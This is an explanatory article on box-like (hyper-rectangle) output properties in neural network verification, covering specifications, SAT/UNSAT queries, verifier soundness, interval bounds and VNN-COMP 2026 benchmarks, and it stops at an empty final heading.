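# Box-like output properties in the formal verification of neural networks

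## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that its outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a given region. Testing checks only a finite number of inputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea of proving a program correct back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and always gives the factorial. Turing could do this because the factorial has an exact mathematical definition. Nobody has an exact definition of "a picture of a cat", which is why people train networks on examples, so they usually can't prove that a network does its whole job correctly. They can prove narrower properties. One of the simplest is a box-like output property, which requires each output to stay between a lower and an upper limit.

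### The network as a function

A feedforward neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, or the distance and speed of a nearby aircraft. The network has one or more hidden layers of nodes between its input and output. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases to fit example data. Verification comes after training, when the weights and biases are fixed.

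The activation function in question here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early algorithm for proving properties of such networks, write a whole layer in one line:

V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i)

Here V_i is the list of values in layer i, W_i is the table of weights, and B_i is the list of biases. The output layer usually has no ReLU, so outputs can be negative. Each ReLU has two straight pieces, so the network is piecewise linear. This means the input region divides into patches, and within each patch, each output follows a single linear formula.

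The running example is a network small enough to compute by hand. It has one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, two hidden nodes and two outputs, and all its biases are zero:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x)

y1 = h1 + h2, y2 = h1 − h2

Three inputs give these values:

| x | h1 | h2 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

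In the last row, h1 receives −0.8 and returns 0, while h2 receives 0.8 and returns it unchanged, so y1 = 0 + 0.8 and y2 = 0 − 0.8. For every input, at most one hidden node is above zero, and its value is |x|. Hence y1 = |x| and y2 = x. Networks used in practice rarely have such a short description, so people need software to reason about them.

### Why testing cannot rule out a bad input

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether y1 can exceed 1. It doesn't in any of the three rows above, and it wouldn't in a million more. But the interval from −1 to 1 contains infinitely many numbers, and *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) points out that nobody can check them all one at a time.

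Even a fine grid of tests can miss a violation, because a network's output can change sharply between two inputs that lie close together. Suppose we add three hidden nodes to the example, ReLU(x − 0.3), ReLU(x − 0.3001) and ReLU(x − 0.3002), and feed them into y1 with the weights 20,000, −40,000 and 20,000. Their combined contribution is zero everywhere except between 0.3 and 0.3002, where it rises to 2 and falls back to zero. At x = 0.3001 the altered y1 is 2.3001. A grid of 10,001 evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1 includes 0.3 and 0.3002 but nothing between them, so every test passes.

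Those weights are absurdly large, but training can also produce hidden bad inputs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small classifiers, each with between 10 and 75 input numbers, to get ten chosen inputs wrong. The training objective pushed each network towards the wrong label on those inputs and the right label on everything around them. The team then searched for mistakes with a standard attack, which follows the network's gradient towards a wrong label, using 1,000 random starting points and 5,000 steps from each. This attack and a second suite of attacks all failed to find 206 of the 260 planted inputs. In the two networks where the team measured the distance, a planted input lay on average less than 0.001 away from one that the network classified correctly.

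The researchers hid these inputs on purpose, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many an ordinary network contains. But it does show that a very thorough search can find nothing even when such inputs exist. Katz and colleagues make the same point about ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They note that earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that even this many cannot prove that a network with continuous inputs has no faults.

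Testing remains useful because a single bad input disproves the property, and a search may find one quickly. Many verifiers start with such a search and need a proof only if it fails. The proof for the original small network is short. If x is at least 0, then h2 = 0 and y1 = x, which is at most 1. If x is below 0, then h1 = 0 and y1 = −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input in the interval, including those a tester would not think to try.

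### What a specification is

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. A specification is a pair of conditions: which inputs to consider, and what must then hold of the outputs. Albarghouthi calls these the precondition and the postcondition and reads the pair as a sentence of the form "for any input x, the neural network produces an output that ...". Liu and colleagues write the same thing with sets. If X is the input region, Y the set of acceptable outputs and f the network, the property is

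x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

"For every x in [−1, 1], y1 is at most 1" is a specification for the small network, and the two-case argument has just proved it. "For every x in [−1, 1], y2 is at least −0.5" is another specification, but it is false, since x = −0.8 gives y2 = −0.8. An input like this, which satisfies the precondition but gives an output that violates the postcondition, is a counterexample. If the input region is reduced to [−0.5, 1], the same requirement on y2 becomes true. So it makes little sense to call an output limit "verified" without naming its input region. A proof doesn't cover inputs outside that region. For example, the small network has y1 = 3 at x = 3, which doesn't contradict the proof that y1 is at most 1 on [−1, 1].

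The most studied specification in the field is robustness. Its input region contains all inputs within a small distance of one example, such as every image whose pixels differ from those of a given photograph by at most 0.1. Its postcondition is that the correct label scores higher than every other label. This postcondition compares outputs with one another, whereas both specifications for the small network compare an output with a fixed number.

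People have to choose the specification, and Albarghouthi considers this harder than the verification that follows. For example, a proof that an image classifier is robust to changes in brightness does not cover rotations. People can list and check more such changes, but they cannot list everything they want from the classifier.

### Queries, and why UNSAT is the good answer

Verifiers check a specification by searching for a counterexample, which is an allowed input with an unacceptable output. Every allowed input has an acceptable output exactly when no counterexample exists, so a verifier can treat a claim about infinitely many inputs as a search for one.

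*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher et al., 2022) defines a verification query as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the network, P is a condition on the inputs and Q is a condition on the outputs that typically describes undesired behaviour. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if some input x₀ meets P and its output N(x₀) meets Q. Such an x₀ is a counterexample to the property being verified. If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) formally defines a network as safe on an input region if and only if the counterexample query is UNSAT.

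The vocabulary catches newcomers out, because "satisfiable" sounds like good news. It is bad news. What an engineer hopes to see is UNSAT, which means that the property holds. For the small network:

- Property: y1 is at most 1. Query: is there an x in [−1, 1] with y1 > 1? The answer is UNSAT, and the property holds.
- Property: y2 is at least −0.5. Query: is there an x in [−1, 1] with y2 < −0.5? The answer is SAT, with x = −0.8 as a counterexample.

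Cohen and colleagues work through a slightly bigger case. Their network has one input, two hidden ReLU nodes with incoming weights 10 and 1, and one output that sums the hidden values with weights 3 and 4. The query is whether an input between 20 and 21 can push the output above 800. For a positive input v, the hidden nodes hold 10v and v, so the output is 30v + 4v = 34v. The output is at most 34 × 21 = 714, so the query is UNSAT. If the limit were 700, the input 21 would make the query SAT.

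A SAT answer is much easier to check than an UNSAT answer, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample and look at the output. An UNSAT answer is a claim about every input in the region, and it normally comes with nothing that can be checked this way, so the user has to trust the verifier.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query without answering "unknown" and reports only real violations. Neither quality is much use without the other. For example, a program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound but would verify nothing. In practice, users set a time limit, and even a complete verifier may reach it without an answer.

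Incomplete verifiers exist because they are faster. Most of them replace the network with an over-approximation, a simpler model that allows every output the real network can produce, and possibly others too. For example, merging the two hidden nodes in the network from Cohen and colleagues into one, with the larger incoming weight (10) and the sum of the outgoing weights (7), gives an output of 70v for a positive input v, always above the true 34v. If the limit on the output is 1,500, the merged network is enough to prove that the real one stays below it, because the merged output is at most 70 × 21 = 1,470. If the limit is 800, the merged network can't prove this. Its output at the input 20 is 1,400, which looks like a violation, but the real output there is 680.

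*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the general pattern of verification by over-approximation. If the over-approximated outputs satisfy the specification, the real outputs do too. If they don't, the violation may not be real, and the verifier must either refine its analysis or stop without an answer. A complete verifier continues refining, typically by splitting the problem into cases, which can take very long for large networks. The distinction between complete and incomplete verifiers is less sharp in practice, since *E-Globe* (2026) presents a formally incomplete verifier that handles nearly all instances.

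For safety work, a false "holds" is much worse than an "unknown" because it could lead an engineer to put a faulty network into service, while an "unknown" leaves the engineer no worse off than before.

### The yearly competition

Researchers compare their tools at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a timeout. Networks come in the ONNX file format and specifications in VNN-LIB, a query language that *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines. The organisers run every tool on rented hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When tools disagree, any tool that reports a violation must support it with a valid counterexample. *The 7th International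 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools from 11 teams and 3,618 instances, with networks ranging from fewer than 300 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 as UNSAT and 1,182 as SAT. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

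## What is a box-like output property, and how does it differ from other output properties?

A box-like output property requires every output of a network to stay between its own lower and upper limits for every input in a given region. It is called box-like because limits on three outputs define a box. Limits on two outputs define a rectangle, and the general term for any number of outputs is a hyper-rectangle. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) uses the phrase "box-like (hyper-rectangle) output properties" to describe what the tool FastBATLLNN can verify.

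The creators of that tool, Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021), in *Fast BATLLNN*, give a formal definition. Let f be a network with m outputs, X the input region, and f(X) the set of all outputs that inputs in X can produce. The property is

f(X) ⊆ [l_1, u_1] × [l_2, u_2] × ... × [l_m, u_m]

Here l_i and u_i are the lower and upper limits on output i. The symbol × means that a list of outputs lies in the box when each output lies in its own interval.

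A limit may be infinite. If l_1 is −∞, output 1 has only an upper limit, and if u_1 is +∞ as well, output 1 can take any value. So "y1 is at most 1", which the small network satisfies for x in [−1, 1], is a box-like property even though it doesn't mention y2. Liu and colleagues describe a hyper-rectangle by a centre c and a radius r for each coordinate, with |y − c| ≤ r. When all the limits are finite, the two descriptions are equivalent. But an interval with only one finite end has no centre, so one-sided properties have to be described by lower and upper limits.

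*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a system that generates specifications from data, uses a box of inputs and an interval of outputs as its standard form, because verifiers handle this form efficiently and it can express many practical requirements, such as a limit on a control signal. The paper also lists robustness among those requirements, but robustness compares outputs with one another, so it has to be rewritten to fit this form.

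### Checking one limit at a time

Ferlez and colleagues call the limits in a box "mutually decoupled". Whether y1 respects its limits doesn't depend on the value of y2. So the property holds exactly when both of these are true for each output i:

- the minimum of f_i(x) over all x in X is at least l_i
- the maximum of f_i(x) over all x in X is at most u_i

Each output of a ReLU network is continuous, so it has a minimum and a maximum over X if X is closed and bounded. A box property with m outputs therefore becomes 2m separate problems, each about a single number. There are fewer if some limits are infinite, because those need no check.

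This works because "for every x, y1 and y2 are both within their limits" means the same as "for every x, y1 is within its limits, and for every x, y2 is within its limits". A verifier can check the two claims separately, just as someone could confirm that everyone in a room is tall and left-handed by checking everyone's height first and then everyone's handedness.

For the small network, where y1 = |x| and y2 = x, the four problems have these answers:

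| Problem | Answer | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of y1 | 0 | x = 0 |
| Maximum of y1 | 1 | x = −1 and x = 1 |
| Minimum of y2 | −1 | x = −1 |
| Maximum of y2 | 1 | x = 1 |

So the network satisfies the box property with y1 in [0, 1] and y2 in [−1, 1], but would violate it if any of these limits were tighter. The lowest y1 and the highest y2 occur at different inputs, but this doesn't matter because each of the four problems involves only one output.

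An input is a counterexample to a box property if its output breaks any one limit, so the unacceptable outputs are all the points outside the box. This region isn't convex, because a straight line between two of its points can leave it. For example, the points (−1, 0) and (2, 0) lie outside the small network's box, on opposite sides, and the line between them passes through the box. Many verifiers require the unacceptable outputs to form a convex set. Ferlez and colleagues point out that such a verifier must be called 2m times to check one box, once for the region beyond each limit.

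They also note a problem at the boundary of the box. If the verifier accepts only regions that include their boundary, the query for the upper limit on y1 has to be "y1 ≥ 1" instead of "y1 > 1". That query returns SAT because x = 1 gives y1 = 1, even though the box allows that value. VNN-LIB's strict inequalities avoid the problem, but not every tool can read them. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate, an early-stage entrant in the 2026 competition, could not read them when its developer submitted it.

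The individual problems can still be hard after decoupling, because the outputs of an ordinary network share hidden layers and a question about y1 alone may involve nearly every hidden node. Ferlez and colleagues worked with special networks in which each output has its own subnetwork, and much of their tool's speed comes from this structure.

### Keeping outputs out of a box

Now suppose the box contains the dangerous outputs, and an engineer wants to know whether any input leads there. Checking each output coordinate separately can't show that such an input exists, because different inputs may satisfy the bounds on different coordinates without any single input satisfying them all.

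Suppose an output of the same small network is unsafe if y1 is in [0, 0.2] and y2 is in [0.5, 1]. Each interval is reachable separately, since x = 0.1 gives y1 = 0.1 and x = 0.7 gives y2 = 0.7. But y1 is at most 0.2 only when x is between −0.2 and 0.2, and y2 is at least 0.5 only when x is at least 0.5. No input meets both conditions, so the network's output is never in the unsafe box.

Checking the outputs separately would not show that every input stays out of the box, because different inputs stay out for different reasons. At x = 0.7, y1 is too high, and at x = 0.1, y2 is too low. A proof therefore has to consider both outputs at the same input. Separate checks can still settle easy cases. If the unsafe box required y1 to be in [1.2, 2], for example, the maximum of y1 would be enough to rule it out, regardless of the value of y2.

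The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 contains real queries of this kind. Ladner and colleagues describe how its creator, Edoardo Manino, turned 100 logical formulas into small networks, with one input between 0 and 1 for each true-or-false variable. The first output, y1, reaches 1 if the inputs are zeros and ones that satisfy the formula. The second output, y2, rises above 0 if any input is a fraction, which would be neither true nor false. The query is whether some set of inputs gives both y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. Any set of zeros and ones gives y2 ≤ 0, so that condition can always be met, whether or not the formula can be satisfied. For half of the networks, no set of inputs meets both conditions.

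The advantage of an unsafe box is that it is convex, so a standard verifier can check it in one query containing all the outputs, whereas a safe box takes up to 2m queries with one output in each.

### Conditions that compare outputs

Many useful requirements say nothing about the size of any output. They say that one output must be larger than another. The basic form is a half-space constraint, a single linear inequality over the outputs:

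c_1 y_1 + c_2 y_2 + ... + c_m y_m ≤ d

The numbers c_1 to c_m and d are constants. For instance, the condition y2 ≤ y1 has c_1 = −1, c_2 = 1 and d = 0. A limit on one output is also a half-space constraint, with every c except one equal to zero. Unlike such a limit, y2 ≤ y1 relates two outputs, so neither can be checked without the other.

A polytope is the set of points that satisfy a list of such inequalities. Every box is a polytope, but most polytopes are not boxes because they have slanted sides. A requirement that all outputs lie in a polytope splits into separate problems, one for each inequality, just as it does for a box. In *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) treat each problem as a maximisation. They move all the terms of the inequality to the left-hand side and find the largest value that side can take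 over the input region. The inequality holds throughout the region if this value is at most zero. A box differs from a general polytope in that each of its inequalities involves only one output.

Comparisons are common because many networks are used to choose between options. Each ACAS Xu network outputs five scores, one for each piece of advice it can give the aircraft, and the system picks the advice with the lowest score. "The system picks option 1" means that y1 is no greater than y2, y3, y4 or y5, which is a polytope with four inequalities. "The system never picks option 1" means that at every input some other score is lower than y1, though not necessarily the same one each time. The unwanted outputs then form a polytope, and the acceptable ones are everything outside it.

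The scores can violate a limit even when the choice meets its condition. For example, adding 100 to all five scores would not change the system's choices, but it might push the scores above all their upper limits.

The most common comparison is robustness around a chosen example, known as local robustness. Liu and colleagues define it with two sets. If x_0 is the example and i* is its correct label, then

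X = {x : ‖x − x_0‖ ≤ ε}

Y = {y : y_i* > y_j for every other label j}

Here ‖x − x_0‖ is the size of the change to the input, and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers usually measure this size by the largest change to any single coordinate, which makes X a box around x_0. Y is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each wrong label, so it is a polytope except that its inequalities are strict. The property is called "local" because it covers only inputs near x_0.

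Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *PEREGRINN*, tested a verifier on properties of this kind. They took 50 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.02 or 0.05. For each of the nine wrong digits, they defined the set of allowed images on which that digit gets the highest score. The network is robust around an image if all nine sets are empty. A single half-space is enough when there are only two labels, as in the competition's safeNLP benchmark, where networks sort sentences into a positive and a negative class.

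Some requirements don't fit any of these forms, because they can't be stated as a set of acceptable outputs. One example is monotonicity, which requires a larger input to give a larger output. For instance, if a database uses a network to estimate how many records match a search, a broader search shouldn't lower the estimate. Checking this requires comparing two runs of the network. Roy and colleagues designed VNN-LIB 2.0 so that a query can refer to two copies of the same network, which the first version of the format didn't allow.

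The small network has examples of the main types, and all of these properties hold for x in [−1, 1]:

| Type | Example | Outputs in each separate problem |
|---|---|---|
| Safe box | 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ y2 ≤ 1 | One |
| Half-space | y2 ≤ y1 | Two |
| Polytope | y2 ≤ y1 and −y2 ≤ y1 | Two |
| Unsafe box | Never y1 in [0, 0.2] with y2 in [0.5, 1] | Two |

### What a box leaves out

The interval hull is the smallest box that contains every output reachable from the input region. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) calls it the "optimal hyper-box approximation". For the small network, it is [0, 1] × [−1, 1], the box from the four problems above. A safe-box property holds exactly when the hull fits inside the required box, so the hull is enough to decide every safe-box property for that input region.

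For other properties, the hull may not be enough. The small network always satisfies y2 ≤ y1, since x is never greater than |x|. But a quarter of its hull's area breaks this condition, including the point (0, 1). The network's outputs form a V, made up of one line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and another from (0, 0) to (1, −1). The hull gives the V's extent in each direction but not its shape, so the hull alone can't prove that y2 ≤ y1.

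Tighter limits on y1 and y2 wouldn't help, because the hull already has the tightest possible ones. In practice, verifiers often have to use a larger box. A simple method computes each layer's limits from those of the previous layer. In the small network, h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 1], so this method gives [0, 2] as the range for their sum, y1. But y1 never exceeds 1, because h1 and h2 are never both positive, and the method doesn't account for this.

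Splitting the input region and using a box for each piece can recover some of the shape that a single box loses. Ferlez and colleagues suggest using boxes adaptively in this way when a single box is too crude. Suppose the requirement is weakened to y2 ≤ y1 + 0.1. For x in [−1, 0], the hull is [0, 1] × [−1, 0], where y2 is never greater than y1, so one box is enough for this half. For x in [0, 1], we can cut the interval into ten pieces of width 0.1. On each piece, y1 and y2 lie in the same interval of width 0.1, so y2 can't exceed y1 by more than 0.1. Eleven boxes therefore prove the weaker requirement.

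No finite number of boxes proves the original property. If x runs from a to b, with a at least 0 and b greater than a, then both outputs run from a to b, and the hull contains the point (a, b), where y2 is greater than y1. This happens however narrow the piece is, because y1 and y2 are exactly equal for positive x, so the property holds there with no margin.

### Adding a layer that subtracts

There's a simpler solution, which is to add a linear layer to the end of the network that outputs the difference:

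z = y1 − y2

The condition y2 ≤ y1 becomes z ≥ 0, a one-sided limit on a single output, so it is a box-like property of the extended network. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses this method for any single linear inequality. It puts the inequality's coefficients into the weights of the new layer and its constant into the bias, then checks whether the minimum of the new output is positive. It extends the idea to whole formulas, also reducing each to one number.

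If a verifier calculates the limits on z from the separate limits, with y1 in [0, 1] and y2 in [−1, 1], the lowest possible difference appears to be 0 − 1 = −1, and the proof fails. This repeats the earlier mistake of combining the lowest y1 with the highest y2. Kern and colleagues describe an extreme case in which subtracting an interval from itself this way doesn't give zero, because the calculation treats the two copies as if they could vary independently.

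The solution is to merge the new layer with the old output layer before calculating any limits. Both layers are linear, so together they make one linear layer:

z = (h1 + h2) − (h1 − h2) = 2 × h2

The h1 terms cancel. Since h2 is a ReLU output between 0 and 1, z lies between 0 and 2, which completes the proof without splitting the input. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes this merging as a way to tighten bounds on differences between scores, and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) uses the same step.

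The method also works for several inequalities at once, with one new output for each. Local robustness then becomes a box property too. Mao and colleagues prove that a continuous classifier always gives label t the highest score, with no ties, if and only if the interval hull of the differences y_i − y_t lies below zero. The hull has to be that of the differences because, as the small network shows, the hull of the original scores can contain points where the wrong label has the highest score, even if the network never produces those points. Whether a property is "box-like" therefore depends partly on which numbers we treat as the outputs.

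The added layer can also handle limits that depend on the input. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark called LinearizeNN, in which a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its creators had approximated the network with simple linear formulas and wanted to prove that the network's output stayed within a given margin of the formulas' output. Because both outputs change with the input, they added a connection that carries the input values straight to the end of the network, followed by a linear layer that can compare them with the network's output. The margin then becomes an ordinary pair of limits on the new layer's output.

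However, Bunel and colleagues stress that rewriting a property in this way doesn't make it simpler to check, because all the ReLUs are still there. Sometimes the rewriting also makes the network more complicated. In a benchmark on power grids, the requirements involve sines and cosines, which the first version of VNN-LIB couldn't express. The benchmark therefore includes these calculations in the network itself, where a verifier has to deal with them.

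### Does the query name the good outputs or the bad ones?

Papers differ on whether the output property describes the wanted or the unwanted outputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) specifies the wanted outputs, and uses SAT to mean that every allowed input produces one of them, so the property holds. The PEREGRiNN paper, which the same two researchers wrote with Khedr that year, specifies the unwanted outputs, and the network is safe if no input produces one. The Fast BATLLNN paper, written by all three a year later, again specifies the wanted outputs and notes that this is the reverse of the usual practice.

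VNN-COMP specification files follow the usual practice of describing counterexamples. For example, Roy and colleagues give a VNN-LIB file that sets ten inputs to zero and then states that Y0 ≤ Y1. Under the competition's rules, an output with Y0 ≤ Y1 would be a violation, so the property to prove is Y0 > Y1, although the file is easy to misread as requiring Y0 ≤ Y1.

A box can specify either the wanted outputs or the unwanted ones, and the verification result can be opposite in the two cases. If [0, 1] × [−1, 1] is the wanted set, the small network satisfies the property for every x in [−1, 1]. If it is the unwanted set, every such x is a counterexample.

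## Why do verifiers check output limits, and where do the limits come from?

Many engineering requirements are ranges to begin with. A generator has a minimum and a maximum power output, and a prediction may be useful only if its error stays below some limit. If a network produces these numbers, the requirement is already a box-like output property. Five of the benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 apply limits like these to practical tasks. The table gives the best tools' results, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

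| Benchmark | What the limits apply to | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ml4acopf | Violations of power-grid constraints | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| NN4Sys | Prediction errors in computer systems | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins RUL | Estimated remaining life of an aircraft part | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| cGAN | Distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| LinearizeNN | Gap between a taxiing controller and a linear formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |

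NN4Sys and Collins RUL also include other types of property, and the totals don't separate them.

### Requirements that are already ranges

The networks in ml4acopf predict how to run a power grid's generators so that the grid meets demand. A usable prediction must keep each generator's power, each voltage and the flow on each transmission line within limits. At every node of the grid, the net power must also equal the sum of the flows on the connected lines.

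A network that predicts continuous values will rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so the benchmark limits the size of the error instead. The second half of each network calculates how far the prediction violates each constraint, and the property allows violations up to a set tolerance. The tolerance also loosens constraints that were already ranges. If a generator can produce at most 100 megawatts and the tolerance is 5 megawatts, a prediction of 103 passes even though the generator can't deliver it.

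NN4Sys contains networks that perform tasks inside computer systems. One example is a learned index, which predicts the location of a database record from its key. Developers can test the network on every key in the database, but *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) points out that its output can be arbitrary for other keys. The specifications therefore cover intervals of keys. One might require that every key between 5,000 and 5,100 maps to a location between 200 and 210.

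α,β-CROWN proved all 194 NN4Sys properties, but the learned index it checked is a simplified one. In the original design, a first network chooses which of several others should make the prediction, and verifiers had trouble with this switch. The benchmark's creators trained one larger network to replace them all, so the proofs don't apply to the original index.

The Collins RUL benchmark comes from Collins Aerospace. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes its network, which estimates the remaining useful life of aircraft components such as bearings. If the estimate is too long, a worn part may stay in service, and if it is too short, the airline replaces a good part. The benchmark's "if-then" properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in certain ranges.

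The benchmark also has robustness properties, in which between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%. Because this network outputs a number rather than a label, robustness means that the estimate must not move too far, which again limits the output to an interval. A third group covers monotonicity under shifts of 5% to 20% in the readings. Seven tools settled all 62 instances and agreed that 17 of the properties were false.

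The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins studied such an estimator because regulators need evidence that a trained network has no unintended behaviour. Maintenance crews use the output on the ground, so a bad estimate is less urgent than a bad steering command. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but the tools need further development to handle larger applications.

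The proofs also don't cover all sensor readings, though an engineer would like the estimate to be stable for all of them. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replace this global property with many local ones, each around a point in the test dataset, because existing tools can check those efficiently. They leave it to future work to determine how closely the local properties approximate the global one.

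### Passing a box to the next component

A proved output box can also serve as the input box for whatever comes next. Let f be a network with input region X, and let g be a second component that receives f's output. If B and C are boxes, then

f(X) ⊆ B and g(B) ⊆ C together imply g(f(X)) ⊆ C

For example, the small network's first output, y1, lies in [0, 1] for x in [−1, 1]. If the next component computes 5y1 + 2, its result must lie in [2, 7]. The people checking that component need only the interval for y1, not the network's weights. If someone later retrains the network, the proof about the component remains valid as long as the new y1 still lies in [0, 1].

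The competition's MetaRoom benchmark passes a box along in this way. It tests whether an image classifier still recognises an object when a robot's camera moves or turns slightly, for instance by a hundredth of a millimetre. The lowest and highest values of each pixel during the movement, calculated from a 3D model of the room, form the classifier's input box. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six.

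The box contains far more images than the camera could produce, because the camera's movement is a single number, while the box has 5,376 ranges whose values can vary independently. A proof still holds for the real images if the box contains all of them, but a counterexample might be an image that no camera movement would produce.

Someone also has to show that the first box contains every possible output. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each generated variation of a sentence into a list of numbers, and the smallest box around these lists is the input region for a classifier. A proof about the classifier covers everything in this box, but another sentence with the same meaning may fall outside it, because the box is built only from the generated variations.

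The cGAN benchmark joins two networks instead of passing a box between them. The first, a generator, takes a requested distance and four other numbers that control the surroundings, and creates a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The second, a discriminator, takes the image and outputs a predicted distance and a score for how real the image looks. The inputs vary within small ranges. The predicted distance must stay within a range that is slightly wider than the requested distance's range and has the same centre, while the score may take any value.

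For this property, a box around the generated image would be very crude, since it would treat every pixel as independent. The joined network creates a whole image as an intermediate step, but it has only five inputs and a limit on one output. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 instances, 12 of them as violations. A third tool, SobolBox, received credit for one more proof, but it estimates the output limits from samples and local searches, and its developer acknowledges that its UNSAT answers are unsound. It also received two penalties on this benchmark.

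We can't tell from a violation here which network is at fault. The generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place, or the discriminator may have predicted the wrong distance for a correct image. A proof has the same weakness, because it shows only that the predicted distance stays close to the requested one, and that could happen when both networks are wrong in the same way.

The purpose of LinearizeNN is to replace the taxiing controller with the simpler linear formulas mentioned earlier. The controller uses camera images, so the benchmark's creators joined it to an image generator. The combined network f takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. Each formula Ax + b applies to one region of these inputs, and the property to prove there is

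L ≤ f(x) − (Ax + b) ≤ U

where L and U are the lower and upper limits on the difference. Once a verifier has proved this for a region, an analyst can replace the network there with the formula plus an unknown error between L and U. Linear formulas are much easier to use when calculating where the aircraft could go over many steps.

Nine tools settled all 60 instances, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. The error limits for the region with the counterexample are too narrow, so an analysis that used them could miss something the real controller does.

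### Limits that suit the tools

Verifiers also check output limits because their main calculation already produces bounds on the outputs. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes bound propagation, a key part of the leading tools, which starts with a box of inputs and calculates a lower and an upper bound on each output. The simplest version is the layer-by-layer method used earlier on the small network, which passes a box from each layer to the next, as in the chain of components above. If the final bounds lie within the required limits, the property holds. If they don't, the property may still hold, because the bounds may be wider than the true range, as they were for y1.

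The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant built by Konstantin Kaulen, suggest how often bound propagation fails to prove a true property when the property isn't split into cases. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples, then tries to prove the property with bound propagation alone. Although its form of bound propagation is tighter than the layer-by-layer method, it proved only 14 of the 59 true properties in LinearizeNN and 26 of the 194 in NN4Sys. A property can therefore be in the right form for the tools and still be hard to prove.

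The VNN-LIB file format also encouraged people to write properties as simple limits. Version 1.0 couldn't compare an output with a linear function of the inputs, which is why LinearizeNN needed extra layers. Version 2.0 allows more complex arithmetic, and every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition now has a version in that format, so people have less reason to turn every requirement into limits.

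### Who chooses the numbers?

Some limits come from physics or equipment. A transmission line overheats if it carries too much power, and a sensor has a minimum and a maximum reading. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, suggests that aviation could start with networks that have a few well-defined sensor inputs with known ranges. For those networks, the sensors' data sheets can supply the input box. A limit on the output may need more judgement. For example, engineers have to decide how much error they can tolerate in an estimate of a bearing's life, because physics doesn't set that limit.

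Benchmark creators sometimes choose limits to keep the problems from being trivial or impossible. The ml4acopf team adjusted both the size of the input changes and the tolerance for violations, checking each time whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. The attack finds none in the final benchmark, but verifiers found six. Although the 62 proofs are mathematically valid, they show that violations stay below a limit chosen partly to defeat an attack. A grid operator would need to decide separately whether that limit is acceptable.

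The limits in TLLVerifyBench have no practical meaning. James Ferlez created this benchmark for the type of network that FastBATLLNN handles. Each network has two inputs between −2 and 2 and one output, and the property compares that output with a random number. Ferlez used sample outputs to make the number about equally likely to fall inside or outside the network's output range. This is a reasonable way to compare tools, but the resulting proofs don't show whether a network is safe.

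### Learning limits from data

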